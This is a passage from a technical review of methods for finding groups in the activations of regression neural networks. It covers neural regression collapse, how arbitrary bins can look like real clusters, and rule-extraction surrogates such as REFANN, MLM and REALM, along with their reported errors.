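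Other settings put most of the signals into groups, but the groups are of little use. The table shows baseline results for 40,000 signals in one layer. "Leaf" selects the smallest branches of the HDBSCAN tree, as Bäuerle and colleagues do, and "excess of mass" is HDBSCAN's standard rule. The last two rows show results after compressing the activations to five dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

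| Selection rule | Minimum group size | Signals left ungrouped | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 5 | 38,947 | 101 |
| Excess of mass | 5 | 1,614 | 3 |
| Excess of mass | 11 | 8,935 | 2 |
| Excess of mass | 13 | 37,495 | 6 |
| Excess of mass, after UMAP | 5 | 21,484 | 998 |
| Excess of mass, after UMAP | 7 | 39 | 2 |

Raising the minimum size from 11 to 13 increases the ungrouped share from 22% to 94%. After compression, raising it from five to seven reduces the number of groups from 998 to two. An analyst who tried only one setting could therefore report two groups or hundreds, depending on the setting.

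The three groups in the second row contain 38,373, seven and six signals, so the result is less successful than it looks from the mere 4% of signals left ungrouped. The team had simulated signals with signal-to-noise ratios spread evenly between −10 and 25 decibels, which gives a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 10.1. The large group has a mean of 7.50 and a standard deviation of 10.10, so describing it amounts to describing the whole dataset.

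The quality scores also give little support to the new version. The density-based clustering validation index, which compares the density inside groups with the density between them and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.06 for the baseline and 0.01 for the new version. Persistence, which measures the range of densities over which a group survives, was 0.12 for the baseline's large group and at most 0.01 for the small ones. The evidence for the new version is therefore mainly its steadier behaviour across settings and a test with unfamiliar signals.

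When Tuononen and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, they saw a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. The baseline produced a single path, and their own version produced two paths that met where the signal was noisiest. The type of radio channel made some difference at high signal-to-noise ratios, but the speed of the user's device and the spread of the signal's arrival times made little.

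This picture needs some caution because it came from UMAP, which can distort shapes. The team suspects that UMAP tears continuous data apart, which would explain the hundreds of groups that appeared after compression. But tearing would make a band look broken, so it can't easily explain why the band looked continuous. HDBSCAN can also miss real groups when the data has hundreds of dimensions. In the receiver's final block, one setting produced 139 groups, some of them at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise range. Even these groups were easier to describe by their position on the band than as separate kinds of signal.

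An earlier experiment supports the finding without clustering. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios*, Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki (2024) trained a second network to predict the signal-to-noise ratio, as a continuous number, from the activations of one layer or channel at a time. It succeeded, and the middle layers were the most informative. When the 2025 team tried to predict arrival-time spread and device speed the same way, the second network mostly memorized its training examples. For arrival-time spread, its predictions for new signals stayed close to the average.

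The raw signal already contains the noise, so a successful prediction doesn't prove that the receiver uses a measurement of it. But there are good engineering reasons to expect a band. Conventional receivers adjust gradually to the signal-to-noise ratio, without switching methods at a threshold. DeepRx also has to output larger numbers when the evidence for a bit is stronger, and the strength of that evidence varies continuously with the noise.

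### Why regression networks tend to form a continuum

Research on the last hidden layer gives a more general reason to expect bands in regression. When a classifier trains for a long time on balanced classes, the activation vectors of each class move towards a single point, and these points end up equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. After complete collapse, a ten-class network has ten real clusters in its last hidden layer, and almost any clustering algorithm will find them.

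The activations of regression networks also collapse, but to a different shape. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six datasets: three on controlling simulated robots, two on driving and one on estimating age from photographs of faces. The last layer's activation vectors moved towards a subspace with as many dimensions as the network had outputs. For a network with one output, such as the bike-rental forecaster, this subspace is a line.

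A simplified model explains why. It assumes that training can give each input any last-layer activation vector h, and that the loss penalises long vectors as well as errors. Let w be the output weights, y the true value for one input and ȳ the average of all the true values, which the model uses as the output's constant. The part of the loss that depends on h is then:

½(w·h + ȳ − y)² + ½λ‖h‖²

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Any part of h at right angles to w makes the vector longer without changing the forecast, so the best h has no such part. Minimising over the rest gives:

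h = (y − ȳ) w / (‖w‖² + λ)

Every input therefore lies on the line through w, at a signed distance from the centre proportional to y − ȳ. If the average hour has 200 rentals and one unit on the line represents 100 rentals, the hours with 100, 300 and 400 rentals lie at −1, 1 and 2. The inputs have a gap between them on the line only where the true values have one.

An input's position on the line also determines its forecast. For two inputs in a fully collapsed layer, the distance between their activation vectors is the difference between their forecasts divided by the length of w. Clustering these vectors therefore gives the same groups as clustering the forecasts, which an analyst could do without looking at the activations.

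The model leaves out some features of real networks. For example, ReLU units can't produce negative activations, so a layer of them can't be centred on zero as the formula requires. But the collapse was measured in ordinary networks with ReLU units. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found it in several layers near the output, not just the last, both in fully connected networks with eight layers and in larger convolutional ones. In the collapsed layers, nearly all the variation lay in as many directions as there were outputs, and a linear formula could predict the true values about as well as the whole network could. The earliest layers had not collapsed.

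In one of their tests, the network had four outputs, one for each of four measurements of the same computer program's running time. Because these measurements rise and fall together, the network's later layers varied mainly along one direction. The number of outputs is therefore only an upper limit on the dimensions that a collapsed layer needs.

#### When collapse does not happen

Collapse depends on weight decay, the part of the training loss that penalises large weights. Andriopoulos and colleagues saw collapse emerge with a small amount of weight decay, but not without it. Rangamani and Unal trained driving networks with too little weight decay for full collapse, and the networks still had low training and test errors. A regression network can therefore be accurate without a collapsed last layer, so an analyst should measure the collapse before relying on the theory.

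Without collapse, a clustering algorithm that uses distances could also separate inputs by a difference that has no effect on the forecast. Suppose the last layer has two units, both with an output weight of 1. The activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) are far apart, but each adds 4 to the forecast. Andriopoulos and colleagues prove that, without any penalty, the simplified model allows an unlimited number of such differences, because the output weights cancel them.

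Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps a network perform well on new data. Rangamani and Unal think it does, and observed only small gaps between training and test error in collapsed networks. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that stronger collapse goes with higher test error. It finds that the features in collapsed networks usually have fewer independent directions of variation than the true values, so they can't fully represent those values. For instance, a network can't recover two independently varying outputs from positions along a single curve. The dispute matters less for clustering because neither side describes separate groups.

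### How bins can pass for groups

A common way to judge a set of groups is to calculate how much of the variance they explain, which is the share of the total squared spread that remains when each value is replaced by its group's average. This share can be very high even when the values form a continuum with no distinct groups.

Suppose a network's forecasts are spread evenly over a range of width L, so their variance is L²/12. Now cut the range into K equal bins. Each bin has width L/K, so the variance within it is L²/(12K²). The share of the variance left inside the bins is 1/K², and the bins explain the rest:

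explained share = 1 − 1/K²

Splitting forecasts from 0 to 500 bikes into five equal bins reduces the standard deviation from about 144 overall to about 29 within each bin, and the bins explain 96% of the variance. Equal bins are also the best k-means solution here, so the algorithm will return them if it works well. For a single bell-shaped cloud, even the best possible cuts explain slightly less of the variance.

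| Number of bins | Explained, even spread | Explained, one bell-shaped cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% |
| 5 | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% |

When the data contain real groups, the right number of bins explains more of the variance than it would in data without groups. If half the forecasts lie around 100 and half around 400, with a standard deviation of 15 within each half, two groups explain 99% of the variance instead of 75%. The 96% figure therefore means little until an analyst compares it with the figure for data without groups. The formal tests are based on this comparison.

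A high share of variance explained by few groups suggests that the data have few dimensions. If the points are spread evenly over a square instead of a line, a grid needs 25 cells to explain 96% of the variance. In a collapsed regression network, five groups can explain nearly all the variance because the activations lie close to a line.

The bins will also be easy to describe. In the bike data, the highest bin would probably contain mostly warm late afternoons and the lowest mostly the early hours of the morning, because the forecast depends on the time and the weather. A rule for the highest bin could pass a test on held-out hours, although the bin has no natural boundary.

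Such groups would hide how similar the receiver's signals are. If its signal-to-noise range were divided into five equal bins, each would be 7 decibels wide. An analyst might call the second bin "noisy" and the third "moderate", with the boundary between them at 4 decibels. Signals at 3.9 and 4.1 decibels would be in different groups although they are almost identical, while signals at 4.1 and 10.9 decibels would be in the same group.

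#### Bins as summaries

Bins are still useful. Doctors group patients by age without assuming that people change abruptly between one group and the next, and an engineer can learn a lot from a receiver's error rate in each 7-decibel bin. Five bins of bike forecasts, each with its average, its range and a few typical hours, are quicker to read than 17,000 records. If the largest errors all fall in one bin, the analyst knows to examine the records in that bin.

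However, the analyst can't claim that the network has five modes of operation, because the number five was a choice, and six would have explained slightly more. The edges of the bins also don't show where the network changes its behaviour, so the analyst shouldn't tell a user that a forecast would be different in kind if the hour had fallen just across an edge. Where a single quantity orders the inputs, naming it is often the better explanation. "The activations follow the signal-to-noise ratio" is shorter and more accurate than a description of five groups.

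### Where real groups could come from

A regression network's activations can still form natural groups if the inputs or the true values have gaps. In the bike data, each hour either falls on a working day or doesn't, and if the first layer gives that input large weights, its activations may form two separate clouds. The true values have a gap if, for example, a shop sells only cheap cables and expensive computers. A network that predicts the shop's prices will probably separate the two products even in a collapsed layer. In both cases, clustering the raw inputs or the forecasts might find the same groups. An analyst learns something about the network from clustering its activations only if this finds groups that both simpler methods miss.

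A network can also treat two sets of inputs differently without leaving a gap between their activations. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). As x rises from −1 to 1, the activation vector moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 0). These points form one connected path, so an algorithm that separates clusters at sparse areas would find nowhere to divide it. But the output falls along the first half of the path and rises along the second, so an exact description needs two linear formulas, one for each half. Groups of this kind depend on how the output responds to the inputs, and an analyst can look for them by fitting a simple formula to each candidate group and measuring the error.

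## Replacing the network with one simple model per group

If groups of inputs capture how a network behaves, one linear formula per group should closely approximate the network's predictions. Researchers have built such predictors for more than twenty years, and much of the numerical evidence for grouping in regression networks comes from these predictors' errors.

A low error from many groups is weak evidence for those particular groups, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For example, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single line for y = x² has a root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of 0.075. Fitting a separate line in each of five equal bins reduces the RMSE to 0.003, although nothing about the curve changes at the four cuts. The evidence would be stronger if the groups gave a lower error than the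 same number of groups formed in a simpler way.

A formula's predictions can be compared with the true values, which measures accuracy, or with the network's outputs, which measures fidelity. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), lists the two as separate measures of quality. Papers on the main regression methods report mostly accuracy, which doesn't show how closely the formulas follow the network.

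### Rules from networks with one hidden layer

REFANN, an early method for regression, works on networks with a single hidden layer. Setiono, Leow and Thong introduced it in *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, and Setiono, Leow and Zurada (2002) tested it on 32 benchmark datasets in *Extraction of rules from artificial neural networks for nonlinear regression*. The hidden units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. REFANN replaces this curve with three straight pieces, which gives the units distinct states.

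The middle piece is a line through zero with a slope of 1. Each outer piece is the tangent to the curve at the most extreme sum in the training data, whose size is m. The pieces meet at a distance s₀ on either side of zero:

s₀ = (tanh m − m(1 − tanh² m)) / tanh² m

A hidden unit is in its low state if its sum is below −s₀, in its high state if the sum is above s₀, and otherwise in its middle state. Inputs that produce the same combination of unit states form a group and share a linear formula. Eight hidden units allow up to 3⁸ = 6,561 groups, so REFANN first removes hidden units and inputs whose removal doesn't make the network less accurate.

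In one example, Setiono and colleagues trained a network to predict the performance of computers from six specifications, using a dataset of 209 models. Pruning left only one of the eight hidden units and four of the six inputs. The result was two groups, with these formulas:

Slower computers: 5.0 + 0.0036a + 0.0032b + 0.309c + 0.337d

Faster computers: −453.0 + 0.0159a + 0.0143b + 1.366c + 1.490d

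Here a and b are the minimum and maximum main memory, c is the cache memory and d is the maximum number of channels. On 21 test computers, the RMSE was 15.8 for the network, 21.5 for the two formulas and 42.5 for ordinary linear regression.

Using two formulas instead of one halves the error, but they don't describe two kinds of computer. Both formulas depend on the same weighted sum of the inputs, so every slope in the second is about 4.4 times the matching slope in the first. At the boundary, their forecasts are almost the same, between 135 and 138. The network places all the computers on one scale and applies a curve that gets steeper along it, and REFANN cuts that curve in two. The position of the cut depends on the data. Here m was about 1.38, which gives an s₀ of 0.74, but a single computer with a sum of size 2 would raise s₀ to 0.89.

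The boundary is a weighted sum of four inputs, which is hard to interpret. REFANN can therefore run a decision-tree algorithm to find conditions on single inputs that separate the groups. For a network that predicts how many miles a car travels per gallon, one rule covers cars from 1976 or earlier with more than 130 horsepower. The test RMSE was 3.00 before and after this simplification, compared with 2.91 for the network and 3.65 for linear regression.

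Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010) write in *An Algorithm to Extract Rules from Artificial Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis* that the 2002 version allows three or five pieces per unit, and they doubt that this will work for complex problems. Five pieces follow the curve more closely, but the number of possible groups rises to 5ᴴ for H hidden units. Saito and Nakano also published a method in 2002 for extracting regression rules, each with a condition and a formula.

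### Groups that combine several layers

Deeper networks have several layers that could be used to form the groups. *YASENN*, by Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018), uses all of them. It fits a small decision tree to the activations of each layer, starting with the inputs, and each tree predicts the part of the network's output that the earlier trees missed. Inputs that fall into the same leaf in every tree form a group.

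Zharov and colleagues tested YASENN only on classifiers, although they consider the extension to regression obvious. In one test on film reviews, two groups both had outputs close to "positive", but reviews in one group contained words of praise, while those in the other merely lacked negative words. Grouping by output would have hidden this difference. They also recommend withholding explanations for inputs where the trees reproduce the network poorly, such as the worst 5%. This is a useful precaution for any surrogate, because the average error can be low even when errors on some inputs are large.

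#### Merging cells with similar formulas

In *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, Seo, Lin and Li (2021) fit a linear formula to each group instead of a constant. Their method, MLM, starts by clustering each layer's activation vectors separately with a Gaussian mixture. Inputs that fall in the same cluster in every layer form a cell. For the bike data, they used three hidden layers of 30 units each and 100 clusters per layer. Of the million possible combinations of clusters, 1,712 occurred.

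A cell contains about ten hours on average, too few to estimate a formula with 16 slopes and a constant. MLM therefore adds 100 artificial inputs close to the cell's average and labels them with the network's outputs. In a typical cell, the formula depends far more on these outputs than on the recorded rentals.

Next, MLM merges cells whose formulas give similar predictions. If m₁ and m₂ are the formulas for two cells, the distance between the cells is the average of

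(m₁(x) − m₂(x))²

over the real and artificial inputs in both. If one formula is 40 + 3x and the other is 45 + 3x, the distance is 25 wherever the inputs lie. Hierarchical clustering with Ward's method then merges the cells into the number of groups that the analyst requests. Cells with very different activations can end up together if the same formula suits both, which is sensible because different on/off patterns can share a formula.

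MLM makes predictions for new inputs without running the network. It models each group with Gaussian distributions over the original inputs and uses them to estimate the probability that a new input belongs to each group. It then averages the outputs of the groups' formulas, weighted by those probabilities.

Seo and colleagues merged the 1,712 bike cells into 150 groups. They also applied MLM to the California Housing data, which is used to predict a district's median house value. There they merged 64 cells into 30 groups. In the housing formulas, greater house age tends to raise values near the coast and lower them inland, a pattern that a single linear formula can't express. But they found no concise rules for the groups. The rule they give for the largest group has seven conditions, including one that excludes latitudes between 40.1 and 40.9.

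They also acknowledge that many hours in the bike data belong to very small groups, where the method behaves much like predicting from the nearest neighbour. If each group held only one hour, the predictions could still be good, but each formula would explain only that hour. Seo and colleagues describe MLM as a stand-alone predictor, not as an explanation of a network in operation.

#### SEE-Net and MASALA

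Seo and Li's SEE-Net (2024) also combines clusters from several layers and fits linear formulas. Cheng and colleagues say it differs in first converting the network into a form designed for interpretation, which can require additional training.

*MASALA*, by Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, explains a model's forecasts without using activations. It divides each input feature's values into ranges where the model's output changes roughly linearly. To explain the forecast for an input, it collects the training inputs that fall in the same range as that input on every feature, and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for them. Inputs with the same combination of ranges get the same formula, so the combinations act as groups.

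Anwar and colleagues measured fidelity on a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, which they trained to predict the air temperature at Heathrow Airport. On randomly chosen test inputs, MASALA's formulas differed from the network's forecasts by 0.50 degrees on average. LIME's average difference rounded to 0.00 degrees when its altered copies of an input were very close to the original.

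LIME's perfect score illustrates the same problem as the curve y = x², because a line fits almost anything over a tiny neighbourhood. Its explanations of the same forecast also varied considerably when Anwar and colleagues repeated them. Wider neighbourhoods made the explanations more consistent, but the average difference rose to 4.66 degrees at the widest setting. Fidelity is therefore informative only when reported with the range of inputs over which a formula has to hold.

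### REALM: groups from a simpler network's on/off patterns

MLM and SEE-Net cluster activation vectors, so two inputs with the same on/off pattern can be put in different groups even though the network applies the same formula to both. REALM, Cheng and colleagues' method, avoids this by clustering the patterns themselves.

The method first uses distillation, which trains a second network, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. For the bike and housing data, the student has a single hidden layer of 256 units. A wide, shallow student usually has fewer activation regions than a deep teacher, and distances between shorter activation patterns are more reliable. Here, however, the pattern shortens only slightly, from 320 entries to 256. A single layer of 256 units can still divide the 19-dimensional space of bike inputs into as many as 3 × 10²⁸ regions, so clustering is still necessary.

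REALM represents each group by a centre, a list of 256 numbers that starts as the pattern of a randomly chosen training input. The distance from an input's pattern s to a centre μ is

D = (1/n) Σ (1 + (ω − 1)sⱼ)(sⱼ − μⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the n hidden units and ω is the extra weight for units that are on. The input's degree of membership in each group is proportional to exp(−βD), and training adjusts the centres to reduce the average distance while β gradually rises.

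For example, suppose an input has the pattern (1, 0, 1) and the centres of two groups are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Each centre differs from the pattern at one unit. With ω = 2, the setting for the housing data, the distances are 0.33 and 0.67. The second is larger because the mismatched unit is on in the input's pattern. When β is 1, the input belongs 58% to the first group and 42% to the second. When β is 10, it belongs 97% to the first. In REALM, β can rise to 150, so by the end most inputs belong almost entirely to one group.

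With the groups fixed, REALM fits a linear formula, called an expert, to each one. The final forecast is the average of the experts' outputs, weighted by the degrees of membership. REALM trains the experts mainly on the true values. It uses the teacher's forecasts in this step only when a group has fewer than a minimum number of training inputs (50 for the bike data and 100 for the housing data), adding artificial inputs labeled with those forecasts. The housing model has 150 groups and about 13,200 training inputs, an average of 88 per group, so these additions are probably common there.

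The last component is the explanatory gate, the weighted-score model that predicts an input's group. An analyst can read the gate's weights to see why an hour is in its group, and the expert's slopes to see how the forecast is calculated.

The formulas are fairly long. In the largest group, the bike expert used 17 of the 19 inputs on average, and the housing expert used all eight. Slopes can also change sign between groups. The slope for house age is 0.74 in one housing group and −0.33 in another, which is consistent with the contrast MLM found between coastal and inland areas.

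### How well the formulas predict

The table gives the test RMSE from the two studies, in bikes per hour for the bike data and in units of $100,000 for the housing data. The REALM figures are averages over five runs. For the single linear formula, the REALM study uses LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large slopes. The MLM study uses ordinary linear regression for housing and Poisson regression, a variant for counts, for bikes.

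| Model | Bikes, REALM study | Bikes, MLM study | Housing, REALM study | Housing, MLM study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89.4 | – | 0.461 | – |
| Original network | 89.5 | 47.6 | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Student network | 90.4 | – | 0.525 | – |
| Random forest | 94.5 | 52.2 | 0.536 | 0.554 |
| REALM | 142.3 | – | 0.608 | – |
| Single linear formula | 203.5 | 140.3 | 0.830 | 0.727 |
| SEE-Net | 263.0 | – | 3.893 | – |
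| MLM, cells | 875.5 | 60.9 | 0.651 | 0.570 |
| MLM, merged groups | 823.2 | 66.7 | 0.682 | 0.584 |

Cheng and colleagues find in their own study that REALM is the most accurate of the interpretable models. It closes 54% of the gap between the single linear formula and the teacher on the bike data, and 70% on the housing data. XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees, are about as accurate as the teacher or more so, but they are also hard to interpret.

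The loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the grouping. Distillation raises the bike error by 1%, from 89.5 to 90.4, and replacing the student with 50 linear formulas raises it by another 57%. Cheng and colleagues argue that the student is approximately linear within each group and cite REALM's performance as support. This is plausible on the housing data, but on the bike data, formulas that followed the student closely would have an error near 90, and the actual error is much higher.

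#### The rivals' scores

The REALM study's scores for MLM and SEE-Net should be read with caution. MLM's error on the bike data is 875.5, with a standard deviation of 379 over the five runs. The hourly counts have a standard deviation of about 181, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 181 on randomly chosen hours. An error almost five times as large suggests that MLM failed in this setup, and Cheng and colleagues call its results unstable. Inexperience with the methods is an unlikely reason, since Jia Li co-authored all three.

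The test set may be part of the explanation. LASSO, which has no random step, had exactly the same bike error in all five runs, although its housing error varied. The bike runs therefore probably shared one test set, even though the paper describes the splits as random. LASSO's error of 203.5 is also higher than the error from always predicting the average on randomly chosen hours. Both results would make sense if the test set consisted of the latest months, when rentals were higher than earlier. A linear formula fitted to a small group can be very inaccurate on inputs outside the range it was fitted to.

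Comparing REALM's bike error of 142.3 with MLM's 66.7 would be unfair, because even the random forest has almost twice the error in the REALM study as in the MLM study. Comparing each method with its own study's network is more reasonable. The error of MLM's merged groups is 40% above its network's, and REALM's error is 59% above its teacher's. However, MLM used 150 groups and REALM used 50, so neither method is clearly better on the bike data.

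The housing data allow a closer comparison because the two networks are equally accurate. MLM's published error is 0.584 with 30 groups, while REALM's is 0.608 with 150 groups. This gap is small enough that it could come from the studies' different splits or slightly different inputs, but the figures still don't show that REALM is more accurate than MLM.

### What accuracy leaves open about the network

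Cheng and colleagues don't report how closely REALM or the student reproduces the teacher's forecasts, but the accuracy figures give lower and upper bounds on the difference. If two models have RMSEs of a and b on the same inputs, the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts is at least |a − b| and at most a + b.

On the bike data, REALM's forecasts therefore differ from the teacher's by at least 53 bikes an hour and at most 232. Even the lower limit is more than half the teacher's error. An analyst who uses REALM to explain a teacher's forecast of 300 bikes may get formulas that add up to 250.

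The difference between the student's and the teacher's forecasts lies between 0.9 and 180. The two models are almost equally accurate, but they may make different mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the forecasts would differ by about 127. The true figure is probably much lower, because the student was trained mainly on the teacher's outputs, but the published results don't include it.

Even a student that copied every forecast exactly could have different groups from its teacher. Suppose the teacher computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the student has the same units plus two more, each computing ReLU(x − 0.5), with output weights of 1 and −1. The two extra units cancel, so the output is unchanged. But the student's on/off pattern now changes at 0.5 as well as at 0, giving it three groups instead of the teacher's two. REALM's groups are unions of the student's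 activation regions, so any claim about how the teacher groups its inputs needs separate evidence.

The teacher's exact local formulas could provide that evidence. An analyst could compute the teacher's slopes for every hour in a group and compare them with the slopes of the group's expert. If the slopes agreed for most hours, the group would describe the teacher's behaviour, whichever network the group came from.

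#### How well the gate explains the groups

Cheng and colleagues evaluate the gate separately, using the area under the curve (AUC) averaged over the groups. For each group, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC is 0.988 on the bike data and 0.738 on the housing data. They attribute the lower figure to the housing data's 150 small, fragmented groups.

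An AUC of 0.988 means that about 1.2% of the hours outside a group outrank a typical hour in it, not that the gate assigns 98.8% of hours correctly. The bike test set has about 3,500 hours, or 70 per group on average, so about 41 hours from other groups rank above a typical member. For a housing group of average size, over 1,000 of the 4,100 districts outside the group do. The gate's weights therefore summarize the bike groups fairly well but the housing groups poorly.

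In a variant called REALM-EG, the gate assigns the inputs to groups itself, and the experts are then refitted. This variant was slightly more accurate than the original on both the bike and the housing data. On the housing data, however, the gate recovers the original groups poorly. If a noticeably different grouping predicts equally well, REALM's accuracy can't show that the groups from the activation patterns are the right ones.

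#### Replacing the formulas with averages

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the predictions depend mostly on the groups or on the linear formulas by replacing each expert with a constant, which for regression was the average true value in the group. Performance fell on all six datasets in the study, four of which were for classification. The researchers conclude that the groups break a nonlinear problem into parts that linear models can handle.

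The bike groups in this experiment must combine hours with quite different student forecasts, because narrow forecast bands would have given a much lower error. Cutting forecasts between 0 and 1,000 bikes into 50 equal bands, each 20 bikes wide, and predicting the average in each would raise the error only from the student's 90.4 to about 90.6. Predicting the average in each of REALM's groups gave an error above 142.3.

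The same calculation shows that accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Fifty bands of the student's output would predict much better than REALM's 50 formulas, but the bands wouldn't explain how the weather or the hour affects the forecast.

Formulas would have a lower error than averages in almost any division of a sloping surface, so their advantage does not show that the groups have natural boundaries either. For the curve y = x², averages in five equal bins have an error of 0.066, while lines in the same bins reduce it to 0.003. A more informative experiment would fit linear formulas to 50 groups made by k-means from the raw inputs and compare their error with REALM's. Neither the MLM study nor the REALM study includes this comparison. On artificial data with five known linear pieces, REALM recovered the pieces better than MLM and SEE-Net did, but that result concerns a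 different kind of task.

### Several features per input instead of one group

All these methods place each input mainly in one group, which requires many groups when several conditions matter independently. Suppose bike rentals depend on whether it is a working day, whether it is raining and whether it is rush hour. If each condition changes the forecast by a fixed amount, three overlapping features are enough to describe the effects. A grouping that gives every combination its own group needs eight groups, or 1,024 for ten conditions.

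*XNNTAB*, by Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), uses overlapping features. It trains a network and then a sparse autoencoder, a second small network that rebuilds the activation vectors of the first network's last hidden layer from a set of features. Only some of the features are active for any one input, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the active ones. To describe a feature, the method takes the inputs that activate it most strongly and searches for a short rule that covers as many of them as possible.

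Elhadri and colleagues tested it on seven classification tasks, and on most of them it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. They did not test it on regression, but the weighted sum would extend naturally to a regression output, where each feature would add or subtract a number of bikes.

Because features overlap, a reader may need many rules to understand one prediction, even though the rules average only two or three conditions. An average decision involved about three active features for spam emails, 29 for income records and 115 for types of forest. The rules are also incomplete. In the income data, one feature responds strongly to 212 people, but its rule, a capital gain above $34,569, covers only 153 of them. Some features have no rule at all but still contribute to the prediction.

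## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Many different groupings can predict equally well, so a low error doesn't identify the right one. An experimenter who builds a known structure into the data can check the groups against it. The experimenter can also change the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as the grouping implies.

### Five planted regimes

Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on a surface they designed. They drew 2,000 random points from a square in which both inputs run from −1 to 1. In the central part, where both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the target is 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Everywhere else, it is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, minus 0.5. The surface therefore has five linear pieces, one in the centre and four sloping sides around it. The targets run from 0 to 1, and the added noise had a standard deviation of only 0.02.

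REALM's groups followed the true boundaries most closely. MLM missed almost all of the centre and the right-hand side, while SEE-Net's groups cut across the true boundaries and only partly recovered the pieces. Cheng and colleagues judged this from a plot of a single set of points. Scoring the methods numerically over many sets would show how large and reliable REALM's advantage is.

Cheng and colleagues also made the task easier for all three methods by setting the number of groups to the true five. On real data the right number is unknown, and prediction error is a poor guide to it. When they varied the number for the bike data, the error was lowest with 10 groups, at 134.7, compared with 142.3 for the 50 groups in their main comparison. But the standard deviation between runs with 10 groups was 14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A further test on a smooth surface with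 no separate pieces would be useful, because a method required to return five groups will return five even there.

The planted pieces also belong to the data, and not necessarily to the network. At the corner (0.5, −0.5) of the central part, the target drops from 1 to 0. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network has to replace the drop with a steep slope, which needs its own linear formulas. Even a network that fits the data very well therefore has more than five pieces. The experiment is good evidence that REALM can use a network to find regimes in data. An experimenter could test whether it can find a network's own regimes by writing the weights by hand, as in the two-unit network, whose four groups follow from its formulas.

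### A planted shortcut

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) planted a misleading cue in the training data of an image classifier. Their method runs k-means separately on several layers of a trained network and records the centre nearest to an input in each layer. An input nearest to centre 2, then 5, then 1 has the path 2→5→1. Inputs with the same path form a group.

The classifier had to distinguish cats from dogs in small photographs. During training, a cat's picture had a red patch with 90% probability, and a dog's picture had a blue patch with the same probability. The network classified 96.5% of test images correctly when the patch colours followed this pattern, but only 54% when they were random. This drop shows, without any clustering, that the network relied on colour, so the groups should separate the images by colour and not by animal.

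Kroeger and Bindschaedler used two clusters in each of three layers and three in the output layer, which allows 24 paths. Three of these paths contained 9,997 of the 10,000 images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The best evidence comes from the few images whose colour and animal conflict. At least 50 of the 52 cats in the blue group had blue patches, and at least 36 of the 41 dogs in the red group had red ones. These images were in the group that matched their colour, although the colour was wrong for the animal. The mixed group suggests that the network had a separate response to images without a useful cue.

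The experiment lacks a control that clusters the raw pixels or the activations of an untrained network. A bright patch might dominate those too, so this control would show how much of the separation came from training.

#### Adapting the metrics to a numerical output

Kroeger and Bindschaedler evaluate paths with four metrics. Two of them need a new definition for regression:

| Metric | Definition for a classifier | Version for a numerical output |
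|---|---|---|
| Path complexity | Number of possible paths: the cluster counts of all layers multiplied together | The same |
| Weighted-path purity | Share of a path's inputs in its most common class, averaged over paths by size | Share of the variance in the true values that the paths explain |
| Decision-alignment faithfulness | How often a random forest that receives only the path predicts the network's class | The forest's error in predicting the network's output |
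| Path agreement | Share of layers in which an input keeps its cluster after a small change | The same, reported with the change in the output |

Purity was 0.96 with the cue and 0.54 without it. These values almost match the network's accuracy because the path includes the output layer and so nearly determines the predicted class. The counts of patch colours are much more informative. The regression version has a different weakness, because even arbitrary bins can explain nearly all the variance. An analyst should therefore compare the paths against the same number of equal bins.

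The number of clusters in the output layer also affects faithfulness. In a network that classifies hair into five categories, faithfulness rose from 81% with five output clusters to about 90% with 15, then levelled off. In regression, a forest can at best predict the average output for each path, so its error is the spread of outputs within paths. More clusters in the output layer would reduce this error simply by dividing the forecasts into narrower bands. To learn what the hidden layers contribute, an analyst should leave out the output layer. In the hair classifier, faithfulness was 78% with the hidden layers alone.

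Path agreement needs the least adjustment, but it can exaggerate small changes. If the activations form a continuous band, an input near the edge of a cluster may switch clusters even though its forecast barely changes.

An experimenter could easily plant the shortcut in regression by adding a meaningless yes-or-no input to the bike data and setting it to "yes" in most busy hours. Once a network is trained on this data, shuffling that input in the test data would show how much the forecasts depend on it. A good grouping method should then separate the hours by this input to the extent that the network uses it.

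### Signals with known errors

In *Explaining Regression Based Neural Network Model*, Millan and Achard (2020) ran an early regression experiment with a known answer. They generated ideal signals, added errors to them, and trained a network to score each signal's quality by its distance from the ideal. Because they had added the errors, they knew which time steps and dimensions should lower the score.

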